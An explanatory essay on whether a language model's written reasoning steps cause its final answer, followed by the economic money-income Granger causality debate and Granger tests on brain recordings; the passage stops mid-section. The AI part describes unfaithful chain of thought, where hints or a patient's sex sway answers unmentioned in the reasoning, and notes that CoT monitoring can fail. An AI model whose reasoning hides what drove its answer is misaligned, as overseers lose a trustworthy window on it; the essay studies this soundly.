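# Whether earlier reasoning steps cause a language model's final answer

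## What it would mean for a reasoning step to cause the answer

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. Models that write one do better on arithmetic, logic and other problems with several steps. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, give a small example. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, for the sum of 204 and 443. After some preamble it typically went through three steps:

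1. 204 + 400 = 604
2. 604 + 40 = 644
3. 644 + 3 = 647

It then answered 647.

The three lines above that answer may have produced it, as most readers would assume, but a model of this kind may also be able to add two three-digit numbers without writing anything down. In that case, the answer could have been 647 whatever the lines contained. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the model produces its reasoning before its answer, but "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". The question here is whether a causal relationship exists all the same, and what evidence could establish it.

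### How a model produces the text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling program draws one token using these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Suppose that after "644 + 3 =" the model gives 647 a probability of 0.9 and 657 a probability of 0.1 at temperature 1, which are odds of 9 to 1. The odds become 81 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and 3 to 1 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token. Lanham and colleagues drew 100 chains for each question at temperature 0.8. At such a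 setting, the same question yields different chains and sometimes different answers, so a causal effect has to appear as a change in how often the model gives an answer.

For a question Q, a chain C and an answer A, *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes the whole process as

p(C, A | Q) = p(C | Q) · p(A | Q, C).

The last factor contains both the question and the chain, so the formula doesn't determine which of them the answer depends on.

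The model's architecture also leaves open whether the steps cause the answer. At each token's position, the model computes a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. An operation called attention lets a layer at one position use activations from earlier positions, weighting some more heavily than others. The software stores what later positions need from those activations, so information from the positions of "604" and "644" is available when the model writes its final 647. Information from "204" and "443" in the question can also reach the answer directly, without passing through the steps.

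Information in a language model moves up through the layers and forward through the text, never back down, so a result from the top layer can re-enter at the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, calls the tokens a bottleneck because any calculation with more consecutive stages than one pass through the layers allows, such as a long derivation, has to go through them. A shorter calculation, such as a three-digit sum, may fit into one pass.

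Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that reasoning steps matter more on harder problems. They corrupted a single step, cut off the rest of the chain and let the model continue. Across three model families, the written steps constrained the continuation more when the task was harder for that particular model.

### Three possible structures

There are three main ways to connect question, reasoning and answer with arrows that stand for causal influence. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) name them as follows.

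In a causal chain, the question influences the reasoning, and the reasoning influences the answer. The numbers 204 and 443 influence the three lines of reasoning, and those lines alone determine the answer, 647.

In a common-cause structure, the question causes both the reasoning and the answer, and neither affects the other. The three lines agree with the answer because both derive from the same two numbers.

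In full connection, all three arrows are present. Bao and colleagues regard this as the natural state of a language model because every token can depend on every earlier one, but on a particular task a model may behave as if some arrows were missing.

In their experiments on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the effect of the reasoning on the answer varied by task. When the model added six- and nine-digit numbers, replacing the digits in its reasoning with random ones lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while adding a wrong suggestion to the instruction ("I think the correct answer is...") lowered it to 22.8%, which fits the common-cause pattern. On multiplication, random digits in the reasoning lowered accuracy from 45.4% to zero. The model and the style of working were the same for both tasks, so there is no single answer to whether this model "uses" its reasoning.

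The size of an effect is more informative than the name given to the causal structure, because Bao and colleagues draw an arrow whenever an effect is statistically significant. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to newer models. It classes DeepSeek-R1 as a causal chain on a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, where randomising the reasoning steps lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 85.8%. In an ideal causal chain, the answer comes entirely from the reasoning, but R1 still answered most of the problems correctly. This may be because R1 first writes a separate, longer thinking text, which the experimenters left in place.

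### Intervening on a step

A common cause is a third factor that produces both the supposed cause and the effect. The standard example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm. The needle moves first and predicts the storm well, so it would do well on a test such as Granger causality, which economists use to check whether earlier values of one variable help predict later values of another. But turning the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

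Turning the needle by hand is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and observing what changes. The probability of a storm after this intervention is written P(storm | do(needle = low)), while P(storm | needle = low) is the probability of a storm when someone merely observes a low reading. In the addition example, an experimenter could overwrite the 604 in the first line with 704 and let the model continue. If the final answer changes to 747, the step influences the answer.

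*CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark paper on causal judgment, calls chain-of-thought reasoning correlational because the model generates each step according to its probability given the earlier text.

That objection conflates two kinds of conditional probability. In the barometer example, the probability summarises past observations. A language model computes its probabilities from the text in its context, so changing that text changes the computation. The model's answers can therefore depend on its written steps even if it learned its probabilities from shallow associations.

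Not every edit is a clean intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions, which in this setting come to the following:

- The edit alone determines what the step says.
- The edit affects the answer only by way of the step.
- Nothing that influences the answer by another route also determines the edit.
- Other causes of the answer, apart from those the step itself changes, stay as they were.

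An experimenter who overwrites the text with a randomly chosen digit easily meets the first and third conditions, but the second is harder to meet. The encyclopedia's example of a violation is a placebo effect, where the act of giving a drug helps the patient although the drug does nothing. Similarly, writing "204 + 400 = 704" changes the step's value but also introduces a visible mistake, which can itself change what the model writes next.

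Kang and colleagues tested this kind of intervention on 256 additions laid out like the one above. They changed a number that the next piece of text should depend on, and on average the model's next output matched the change 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum into its answer, it copied the altered number about half the time and gave the original sum the other half.

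### Total, direct and mediated effects

The question can also influence the answer, and it can do so by different routes. Mediation is influence that passes through the written reasoning. The definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013). Suppose the experimenter changes the question from 204 + 443 to 204 + 543 and records how much more likely the answer 747 becomes.

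| Effect | Question shown | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 204 + 543 | What the model writes for 204 + 543 |
| Natural direct | 204 + 543 | What the model wrote for 204 + 443 |
| Natural indirect | 204 + 443 | What the model wrote for 204 + 543 |

Each row is compared with the original question paired with its own reasoning. More answers of 747 in the direct row mean that the question influences the answer without going through the reasoning text, while more in the indirect row mean that the influence goes through the text. Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, which is measured with the reasoning fixed at a text the experimenter chooses instead of the one the model would naturally have written.

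In medicine, the natural effects are hard to measure because they require knowing what would happen to the same patient with and without a treatment. Language models don't have this obstacle, because an experimenter can save the reasoning chain a model wrote for one question and attach it to another as often as needed.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. If a model outputs 747 when either the question or the reasoning points to it, all three effects equal 1. If the model outputs 747 only when both point to it, the total effect is still 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both zero. A zero in one row of the table therefore does not show that the route plays no part in the answer in normal use.

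"Holding the reasoning fixed" can mean fixing only its words or fixing the model's activations as well. If the experimenter keeps the words but changes the question, the model recomputes its activations at every position of those words, and the new activations can carry information from the new question. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, prevented this by freezing the activations along with the text. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records to sort into ten thyroid conditions, and compared prompts with and without the patient's sex. Inserting the sex while the earlier reasoning and its activations stayed frozen had only about 7% of the total effect. The other 93% is not necessarily the effect mediated by the reasoning, because the direct and mediated effects need not sum to the total. But sex evidently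 had little effect on the diagnosis unless it could alter the reasoning.

All of these are averages over many samples. If an answer appears in 30% of runs without some feature of the prompt and in 50% with it, the total effect is 20 percentage points. Assuming the feature does not suppress other routes to the answer, it contributed to at least two fifths of the answer's appearances in the second group. Bürger and colleagues stress that we cannot tell from the experiment which ones. A difference in rates is therefore not enough to show that this particular 604 produced this particular 647.

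### What a step could contribute

Even when a step has a proven effect on the answer, the effect may come from something other than its content. Lanham and colleagues distinguish three possibilities, and the line "204 + 400 = 604" can illustrate each.

A reasoning step might affect the answer by supplying extra computation, since every additional token gives the model another position at which to compute. A row of dots would do that as well. The step's exact wording might matter, if the choice of phrase or punctuation carries information that a human reader would miss. A paraphrase such as "adding four hundred to 204 gives 604" would then not be an adequate substitute. Or its content might matter, because later steps use the running total of 604. The step works as a reader would suppose only in this last case.

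Overwriting 604 with 704 mainly tests whether the step's content affects the answer. It doesn't change the number of positions or most of the wording, so a null result provides little evidence about whether either of those matters.

### Influence and faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning represents the process that produced the answer. It is different from influence, and a step can have either without the other.

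Suppose the prompt for the addition had included the remark "I think the answer is 657". The model writes 604 + 40 = 654, then 654 + 3 = 657, and answers 657. If correcting the 654 to 644 brings the answer back to 647, the step influenced the answer. But the step presents 654 as the sum of 604 and 40, when the model actually wrote it because of the remark. This example is invented, but the essay *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes the same general pattern in real models, where a hint changes how often a model gives an answer and the chain of thought does not mention the hint.

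The thyroid diagnoses are a less clear-cut example. Bürger and colleagues looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without reasoning, which rules out an answer settled in advance. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, would object to calling this omission unfaithful. They argue that a short text has to leave out most of a model's computation, and that being incomplete does not make an account false. That seems right in general, but it is less reassuring when the omitted factor changed the diagnosis.

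Written reasoning can also describe correctly how the model reached its answer without causing that answer. This can happen with post-hoc reasoning, which is written after the model has settled on an answer. Suppose that, while processing the question, the model adds the hundreds, the tens and the units and arrives at 647 before writing a word. It then writes out those same additions. Overwriting a line would not change the answer, even though the lines are accurate. nostalgebraist compares such a chain to an accurate transcript, and expects to find it mostly on questions that are easy for the model. Lanham and colleagues also allow that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, though they see no strong reason to expect it to be. An overwriting experiment would also find no effect if the model had made up the steps, so only evidence about the activations could distinguish the two cases.

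## Money and income: what economists learned about inferring cause from order

A researcher can test whether the 604 led to the 647 by overwriting the 604 and checking whether the 647 changes. Economists can rarely run such an experiment. No responsible central bank would cut the money supply by a fifth just to measure the resulting recession. From the 1960s onwards, economists therefore tried to learn whether changes in the money supply cause changes in the economy by studying which came first. The resulting debate made Granger causality famous and produced most of the standard objections to it.

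### Money moves first

In 1963 the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz published a history of money in the United States from 1867 to 1960. The stock of money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits, rose and fell with national income, and money growth tended to change first. According to Sims's Nobel lecture, *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects* (2011), Friedman and his allies, the monetarists, concluded that erratic monetary policy was the main cause of booms and recessions, so steady money growth would greatly reduce both. Their opponents, the Keynesians, regarded money as one influence among many.

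An obvious objection is that people may want more money because they are about to spend more. HET Website's *The Money-Income Causality Debate* attributes to the Keynesian economist Nicholas Kaldor the joke that the surge in the money supply every December causes Christmas. The error of inferring cause from order is called *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this". Around 1960, John M. Clark and John M. Culbertson accused Friedman of relying on a spurious correlation, as Hammond (2009) recounts in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, but the best-known version of the charge came ten years later.

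### Tobin's two models

In *Money and Income: Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc?*, James Tobin (1969), a Keynesian at Yale, built two hypothetical economies and compared the timing of money and income in each.

In the first economy money has no effect on anything. The banking system simply supplies whatever amount people want to hold. Money nevertheless turns before income does, and Cagan (1989), in *Money-Income Causality*, explains why:

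1. In a boom, rising incomes bring in more tax, so the government's deficit shrinks.
2. The government issues fewer new bonds, and this reduction outweighs the extra bonds that companies issue to pay for investment.
3. With less financial wealth to hold, people want to keep less of it as money.
4. The money supply follows demand down while income is still rising.

In the second economy money drives income, as Friedman believed. The amount of money people want to hold depends on their "permanent income", roughly what they expect to earn over the long run. If the money supply rises, permanent income has to rise until people are willing to hold the extra money. One good year changes long-run expectations only slightly, so current income has to rise sharply and almost at once, which means money leads income only briefly.

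Friedman and Schwartz had reported that changes in money came long before changes in income. That fit the economy in which money did nothing better than the one in which it affected income. Tobin told a conference in 1969 that the first economy looked "much more like money causing income" than the second.

Friedman replied that he knew timing does not prove causation, and objected that the demand for money in Tobin's first model oddly falls in booms. Cagan added that for most of American history the government's deficit was too small for the model's mechanism to work. These are good reasons to doubt that the model describes the United States. They do less to defend inferring cause from timing, because the model only has to be possible to be a counterexample to that inference.

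Cagan still thinks leads shouldn't be dismissed as irrelevant. Most effects do come after their causes, and a fairly long lead is unlikely to come from feedback, so a lead deserves some weight when other knowledge of the economy supports the same conclusion. He also warns that comparing the *growth* of money with the *level* of income may show a lead even when money and income move exactly in step. If a quantity rises and falls in a regular wave, its growth rate peaks a quarter of a cycle before its level.

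### Granger's definition and test

Part of the trouble with a bare lead is that income also predicts itself. A quarter of strong growth often follows another, whatever money is doing. Clive Granger, a British econometrician, proposed a stricter criterion in 1969. X has to improve the prediction of Y beyond what everything else already known can provide. Hoover (2006), in *Causality in Economics and Econometrics*, gives a later version of the definition, in which X Granger-causes Y if

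P(Yₜ₊₁ | all information up to time t) ≠ P(Yₜ₊₁ | the same information without X).

Nobody can collect all information, so in practice researchers usually estimate two equations:

Yₜ = a₁₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₁₂Xₜ₋₁ + error

Xₜ = a₂₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂₂Xₜ₋₁ + error

Y could be income and X money, both measured every quarter. X Granger-causes Y if a₁₂ differs from zero, and Y Granger-causes X if a₂₁ does. An estimate is never exactly zero, so the researcher uses an F-test to check whether including past values of X reduces the equation's errors by more than chance would. Most applications include several past quarters. If last year's income predicts this quarter's income as well alone as it does with last year's money, then money doesn't Granger-cause income, even if its turning points regularly come before income's.

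### Sims changes the answer

The American econometrician Christopher Sims applied this idea to money and income in 1972. Monetarists had been explaining income by current and past money. Sims reasoned that if income influenced money, future money would also help explain current income, because it would partly reflect that income. Future money did not help. Money Granger-caused income but not the reverse, as the monetarists had hoped. Mises Wire's *Granger Causality* quotes Sims's admission that the method rests on "a sophisticated version of the post hoc ergo propter hoc principle".

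Sims's result was soon challenged. Other economists had long estimated the opposite equation, which explains money by income and interest rates. If Sims was right, that equation should have failed the same kind of test, but the economist Mehra found in 1978 that it passed.

To reconcile the two results, Sims put the variables into a single system, a vector autoregression, in which past values of every variable help predict each one. His 1980 version contained money, production, prices and interest rates. For the years after the Second World War, past interest rates predicted much of the movement in money, and past industrial production predicted a considerable part of the movement in interest rates. Most of the effect on output that economists had attributed to money now appeared to come from the interest rate.

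Sims later worked out how the first result could have arisen without money having any real influence on income. In a 1989 model, the central bank raises interest rates when the money stock grows quickly. Money then appears to cause income even though monetary policy has a negligible effect on output. The economist Fischer Black had suspected something like this from the start, and compared money to a share price. In an efficient market, the price already reflects what the public knows, so other public information can't predict its movements. But the price moves when traders learn something about the future, so it can predict many other things and, by Granger's test, look like their cause.

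In his Nobel lecture, Sims calls the monetarists' view that erratic policy is a major source of fluctuations "essentially incorrect". But in 1986 he estimated that a monetary contraction does reduce output, although unpredictable changes in policy accounted for only a modest fraction of the variation in output. Many later studies found the same. To get this result, Sims had to add assumptions about how the economy works. One was that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, cannot react to a change in output within the same quarter, because the figures arrive too late. That assumption comes from knowing how a central bank gets its data, and regression on the four series could not have supplied it.

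### Weather forecasts and the weather

Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, thought the word "causality" was harmful and proposed calling Granger's concept "precedence" instead. His example is weather forecasts, which regularly precede the weather and help to predict it, though few people believe they cause it.

A defender of Granger can reply that the test needs better controls. Once the equation includes all the pressure readings and satellite pictures that the forecaster used, the forecast adds nothing, and the test correctly finds that it doesn't cause the rain. Leamer anticipates this reply and asks how anyone knows what to include. Nobody puts the money supply into an equation for rain. People include air pressure because they already believe that pressure affects the weather and that forecasters merely collect the readings. There is much less agreement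 about money and income. Leamer lists studies that add no controls and others that control for wages and import prices, for interest rates and federal spending, or for credit, and Sims's results had reversed when the controls changed. Money might merely predict income, as a forecast predicts rain, or it might affect income, as low pressure affects the weather. According to Leamer, studying the two time series can't settle which is true.

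He defines cause in terms of real or hypothetical interventions, which he calls modifications. Forcing the weatherman to predict sunshine would presumably not change the weather, just as turning a barometer's needle does not.

When nobody can carry out the modification, Leamer looks for a *surrogate exogenous variable*, something from outside the system that moves the supposed cause as the modification would. He suggests the weatherman's health, which he supposes alters the weatherman's tendency to make favourable forecasts, much as threatening him with a gun might. If the weather doesn't vary with the weatherman's health, forcing his forecast would not change the weather either.

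Seeding the clouds would also change the forecast, but it wouldn't test whether the forecast affects the weather, because cloud cover affects the weather directly. The forecast and the weather would change together, and a careless observer might conclude that the forecast caused the change in the weather. Cloud seeding breaks the condition described earlier for editing a reasoning step, that an intervention may affect the outcome only through the thing it is meant to change.

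Good surrogates are hard to find. Leamer imagines a statistician who finds that fires do more damage when more firefighters attend, and recommends closing the fire department. Because the number of firefighters depends on the size of the fire, a second statistician instead uses the district's firefighting capacity, which also affects how many attend. But cities may build up capacity where they expect the worst fires, so that choice is suspect too.

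Leamer mentions the wars, foreign events and changes in the Federal Reserve system that Friedman used as "quasi-experiments", because they changed the money stock for reasons other than changes in income. Cagan describes a particularly useful comparison between two banking panics. The panic during the Depression of 1929–33 came with a collapse in the money stock and a severe contraction. When there was another panic in 1914, a law of 1908 allowed banks to issue emergency notes, the money stock did not fall far, and no severe contraction followed. This suggests that the fall in money did harm that a panic alone would not have done. It is only one comparison, between very different years, but it is better evidence for Friedman's view than any number of cases in which money moved before income, because it is closer to an intervention.

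### Relations that survive a change

A policymaker needs to know whether a relation seen in past data will still hold after a new policy begins. Leamer, following earlier econometricians, calls a parameter *structural* if it stays the same under every change in a specified set.

Tobin had made the same point using shoes as an example. If shoe sales and national output had moved together for decades, a government still could not make output grow by 4% a year by ordering shoe production to grow at that rate. The two had moved together because shoemakers responded to demand, and the order would stop them from doing so. Tobin added that, by the monetarists' own account, the Federal Reserve had been acting like the shoemakers, supplying more money whenever demand for it rose. Data from such a period could not show what would happen if the Federal Reserve fixed the growth of money instead.

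The "specified family" matters because a relation can survive one kind of change and not another. Leamer imagines a plant that grows extra roots in an unusually wet season to store water for the future. Someone who waters it for one summer can expect the same response, so the relation between water and roots is structural for brief watering. Under permanent irrigation, however, the plant adapts over many generations and stops growing the extra roots. Records of wet summers would therefore correctly predict the effect of one summer's watering but not the effect of permanent irrigation.

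### A rudder that predicts nothing

A real cause can also fail Granger's test. Hoover's example is a ship in heavy seas. The helmsman uses the rudder to cancel the push of each wave so well that the ship keeps a straight course. Someone who records only the rudder and the course will find that the rudder's position does not predict the ship's direction, although the rudder is keeping the ship from turning.

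The algebra shows how this happens. Let Y be the course and X the rudder's position, and suppose that the true relations are

Yₜ = θXₜ + b₁₁Yₜ₋₁ + b₁₂Xₜ₋₁ + shock

Xₜ = γYₜ + b₂₁Yₜ₋₁ + b₂₂Xₜ₋₁ + shock

The number θ is the rudder's immediate effect on the course, and b₁₂ is its delayed effect. The persistence of the rudder's position from one moment to the next is b₂₂, while γ measures how the helmsman reacts to the present course. Granger's test uses only past values. Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for Yₜ gives the coefficient that the test estimates:

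a₁₂ = (b₁₂ + θb₂₂) / (1 − θγ)

If θ = 0.5, b₂₂ = 0.8 and b₁₂ = −0.4, the numerator is −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0, so a₁₂ is zero for any γ that doesn't also make the denominator zero. The rudder's previous position has a delayed effect of −0.4 on the ship and an effect of +0.4 through its present position, and these cancel. But turning the rudder by one unit now still turns the ship by half a unit.

Hoover points out that such exact cancellation is common when somebody controls a system optimally, because the controller's job is to cancel disturbances. The test can also miss a cause without any cancellation. If b₁₂ and b₂₂ are both zero, the rudder acts at once and its past position contains no information about its present one, so a₁₂ is again zero, whatever the size of θ.

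Central banks are helmsmen of a sort. Buiter (1984), in *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy*, extended Tobin's argument to show that money can fail to Granger-cause output and still stabilise it. A small version with invented numbers shows how. Let y be the gap between output and its trend, and x the central bank's policy:

yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + 0.5xₜ + shock

Without any policy, 90% of a gap carries over into the next period. Now suppose the bank always sets xₜ = −yₜ₋₁ to offset the last gap it saw. Then yₜ = 0.4yₜ₋₁ + shock, and the variance of y falls from about 5.3 times the variance of the shocks to about 1.2 times, so the policy works very well. But past policy adds nothing to a forecast that already uses yₜ₋₁, so the test finds no influence of policy on output. It finds only that output predicts policy.

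In *Why U.S. Money does not Cause U.S. Output*, Rodríguez and Rowe (2002) found some evidence of this in real data. They reasoned that if the Federal Reserve uses money to steady American output, money should not predict that output. But Hong Kong ties its currency to the dollar, so it imports American monetary policy, which the Federal Reserve sets without regard to Hong Kong's needs. In quarterly data from 1986 to 1999, American money Granger-caused Hong Kong's output but not American output.

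The pattern is what the helmsman story predicts, but the sample has only 56 quarters, and the contrast was less clear when Rodríguez and Rowe omitted the other economy's output from each equation. A version of the weather-forecast problem also arises, because the Federal Reserve acts on what it expects to happen, and some of the same events may later reach Hong Kong. Money could then predict Hong Kong's output without affecting it. An F-test alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because it doesn't show whether tighter money came before a slump, as a causal effect would suggest, or before a boom.

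### What a test result can mean

Maziarz (2015), in *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy*, collects the different interpretations that each outcome allows.

| Outcome of the two equations | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Only X helps to predict Y | X causes Y; Y causes X; an effect within a single time interval; a shared long-run trend; measurements too far apart in time |
| Each helps to predict the other | An effect within a single time interval; a common cause |
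| Neither helps to predict the other | An indirect or nonlinear influence; no causal relation |

He concludes that the test is useless to an investigator who knows nothing else about the subject, but investigators usually do know something. If they know that the supposed cause cannot respond to the effect, or that nobody is steering the system, they can rule out some of the entries. Part of their causal conclusion then comes from what they already knew.

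Granger had answers to several of these criticisms. His definition takes into account everything known at the time except the past of X itself, so a weather forecast is not a cause, because the forecaster's data are already included. Hoover's algebra gives this some support. If the two equations contain everything relevant, X can Granger-cause Y only if θ or b₁₂ is nonzero, which means that X truly influences Y. False positives like the weather forecast therefore come from incomplete data. More data would not help with the helmsman or Buiter's central bank, where the test misses a real influence even though nothing has been left out.

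In 1977, Granger and Paul Newbold wrote that "cause" was possibly too strong a term and that "temporally related" might be better, but they kept "cause" because it was simple. By 1980 Granger was defending his right to define the term as he liked, and remarked that he could equally well have called the concept "oshkosh" or "snerd". Leamer compared this to Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, for whom words mean whatever he chooses. I think Leamer has the stronger argument, but only because economists were drawing conclusions about monetary policy from the tests, and nobody would have based policy on them if the concept had been given a meaningless name.

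Granger also dismissed Buiter's models as "academic, sterile and quite unrealistic". He objected that real governments control their instruments imperfectly, have different information from the public and work with faulty models of the economy. Buiter's rejoinder, *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness* (1986), added all of these complications, and policy still worked without Granger-causing its target. Buiter then quoted Granger's own remark from 1980 that "controllability is a much deeper property than causality". They agreed, then, that a finding that X Granger-causes Y does not imply that anyone can use X to control Y.

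Granger was mainly interested in forecasting, where many of these objections matter less. A farmer can rely on a weather forecast without believing that it causes the rain, as long as the forecasts stay accurate. The natural test for that purpose is to predict data not used to estimate the equations. Granger used this test in a 1980 paper with Richard Ashley and Richard Schmalensee. According to Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive William John Granger*, he was disappointed that most researchers instead tested on the same data they had used to fit their equations.

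## Brain recordings: where Granger tests go wrong and what their defenders reply

Neuroscientists want to know which parts of the brain influence which others, which is the economists' problem with many more variables. To record the brain, they use electrodes beside single cells or groups of cells, electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), magnetic sensors, and functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. All of these techniques produce many signals at once, and *Analysis of sampling artifacts on the Granger causality analysis for topology extraction* (2014) lists Granger studies that use each one.

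A Granger test needs only brain recordings, and it gives a separate result for each direction between two regions. Correlation can't show direction, because it is the same both ways. Stimulating or damaging a region could show direction, but researchers can rarely do that to people, and 20 regions have 380 possible one-way connections between them.

*Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram Reveals Abrupt Global Loss of Cortical Information* (2020) is a typical use of Granger tests on brain recordings. The researchers analysed the EEGs of 16 people as the anaesthetic propofol made them unresponsive, and reported that the flow of information across the cortex dropped abruptly. They used the word "causality" by convention, but acknowledged that "Granger precedence" might be more accurate. Leamer had proposed a similar name to economists.

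### One fit or two

In 2017 Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon of Massachusetts General Hospital published *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis from a neuroscience perspective*, a critique that drew at least three replies. They examined a widely used version of the test that the economist John Geweke devised. It measures the influence of X on Y as

F = ln(error variance without X's past / error variance with X's past).

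If X's past halves the variance of the errors in predicting Y, F is ln 2, or about 0.69. If X's past doesn't improve the prediction, F is zero. In theory F can't be negative, because a forecaster can always ignore extra information. Geweke also showed how to divide F among frequencies. This appeals to neuroscientists, who want to know whether one brain region influences another through, say, a rhythm of 10 or 40 cycles per second.

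Stokes and Purdon's first simulation had three nodes that resonated at 40, 10 and 50 cycles per second. Node 1 drove node 2, node 2 drove node 3, and there were no other connections. The usual Granger test fits one model with every node and another without the supposed cause, then compares their errors.

The errors come from the second model, which leaves out one node. That node's influence then appears only through the past values of the other nodes, and it can extend back indefinitely. The true system used three past values of each node, but a second model with three is too short to capture this influence, so its estimates are biased. A model with 20 has so many coefficients that its estimates vary widely from one recording to the next. Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, reran the simulation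 100 times and confirmed both effects. Stokes, in his 2015 thesis *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, also reported false peaks and valleys, and even negative values.

A researcher can avoid the second fit by estimating the full model once and working out mathematically what it implies for the system with one node missing. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, applied this method to 10,000 simulated recordings of the same three nodes, each 500 observations long. No estimate was negative, and the exaggerated bias and variance disappeared. A small bias remained, because estimates that can't fall below zero average slightly more than zero even when there is no influence. Standard methods can correct for that. Faes and colleagues also got accurate estimates from a single fit, as did the third reply,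 *Granger-Geweke causality* (2018).

Barnett and colleagues added that neuroscientists had known about the problem since 2006 and had published solutions before the critique appeared. Stokes had worked out a solution himself in his thesis. In their answer, *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al.* (2017), Stokes and Purdon agreed that a single fit solves the problem and regretted missing some of the earlier work. They also noted that many analysts still fit two models, probably without knowing the danger. The defenders therefore won the argument about the method, but the critique still applies to any published result that came from two separate fits.

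### A measure that ignores the receiver

The second simulation raised a problem that better estimation can't remove. Node 1 drove node 2 and resonated at 50 cycles per second. Stokes and Purdon set node 2 to resonate at 10, 30 or 50 cycles per second, and the measured influence had exactly the same profile across frequencies each time. The measure therefore couldn't help a neuroscientist explain why node 2 oscillates at 10 cycles per second.

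A smaller invented system shows why. Let

yₜ = a·yₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₁ + vₜ,

where x and v are independent random noise with variance 1. A forecaster who knows the past of both x and y fails to predict only v, so the error variance is 1. A forecaster who knows only the past of y also misses xₜ₋₁, and the error variance is 2. F is therefore ln 2 for any value of a, because both forecasters already know the term a·yₜ₋₁.

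Yet a has a large effect on y. If a is 0, raising x by one unit for a moment affects y for only one step, and the variance of y is 2. If a is 0.9, the effect fades slowly and the variance is about 10.5, but F is the same in both cases.

Faes and colleagues think this is perfectly reasonable. They point to a related measure, directed coherence, which gives the share of the receiver's power at each frequency that comes from the transmitter. In the invented system that share is one half whatever a is. Multiplying it by the receiver's total power gives the amount that x contributes to the variance of y, which is 1 out of 2 when a is 0 and about 5.3 out of 10.5 when a is 0.9. Readers can therefore recover the receiver's behaviour if the researcher also reports the receiver's spectrum. Stokes and Purdon complain that many papers don't publish the estimated model, so readers can't break the result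 down into its parts.

Barnett and colleagues reply by distinguishing two kinds of connectivity. *Functional connectivity* is statistical dependence between recorded signals. *Effective connectivity* is the influence of one region on another in a model of the circuit that produced the signals. The systems with a = 0 and a = 0.9 are different circuits, and a study of effective connectivity should distinguish them. The Granger measure quantifies functional connectivity, so Barnett and colleagues don't consider it a fault that both circuits get the same value.

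Researchers often study effective connectivity with dynamic causal modelling, in which they specify several possible circuits and compare how well each explains the data. They need a short list of plausible circuits to start. Barnett and colleagues recommend Granger analysis for exploring data before anyone has such a list.

Defenders of Granger tests say that Geweke's measure describes "directed information flow", which they can define precisely as *transfer entropy*. This is the amount by which X's past reduces uncertainty about Y's next value, beyond what Y's own past and the other recorded signals provide. When all the signals follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, Geweke's measure and transfer entropy are equivalent.

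This defense by Barnett and colleagues is a good answer to the charge that information flow has no clear meaning, but it limits what the measure can establish. Leamer's weather forecast also reduces uncertainty about tomorrow's rain without causing it, so a flow of information in this sense doesn't imply that silencing the first region would change the second.

Stokes and Purdon expected researchers to interpret information flow as mechanism anyway, and some do. *The research progress on effective connectivity in adolescent depression* (2025), a review of brain-imaging studies, presents Granger analysis as a way to find effective connections. It also states that the method "makes no assumptions", but a few sentences later says that it assumes the system is linear and its statistical properties stay constant over time.

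### Four ways to get the wrong answer

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that outside influences, noise and sampling rates still cause difficulties. Yuan and Shou (2022) explain four such failures in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*. Like Leamer, they define cause by intervention, and they ask when the results of a Granger test conflict with that definition.

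A Granger test can miss a real cause when the system is too predictable. Suppose that X and Y each copy the other's previous value. If X starts at 0 and Y at 1, X runs 0, 1, 0, 1 while Y runs 1, 0, 1, 0. Changing Y at any moment would change X at the next, so Y causes X, and X causes Y for the same reason. But X always equals its own value two steps earlier, so Y's past can't improve the prediction of X. The same is true in reverse, and the test detects no influence either way. If each copy contained a small random error, Y's latest value would predict X better than X's own past, because only Y would contain the latest error. In systems with little randomness, though, the improvement can be too small to detect.

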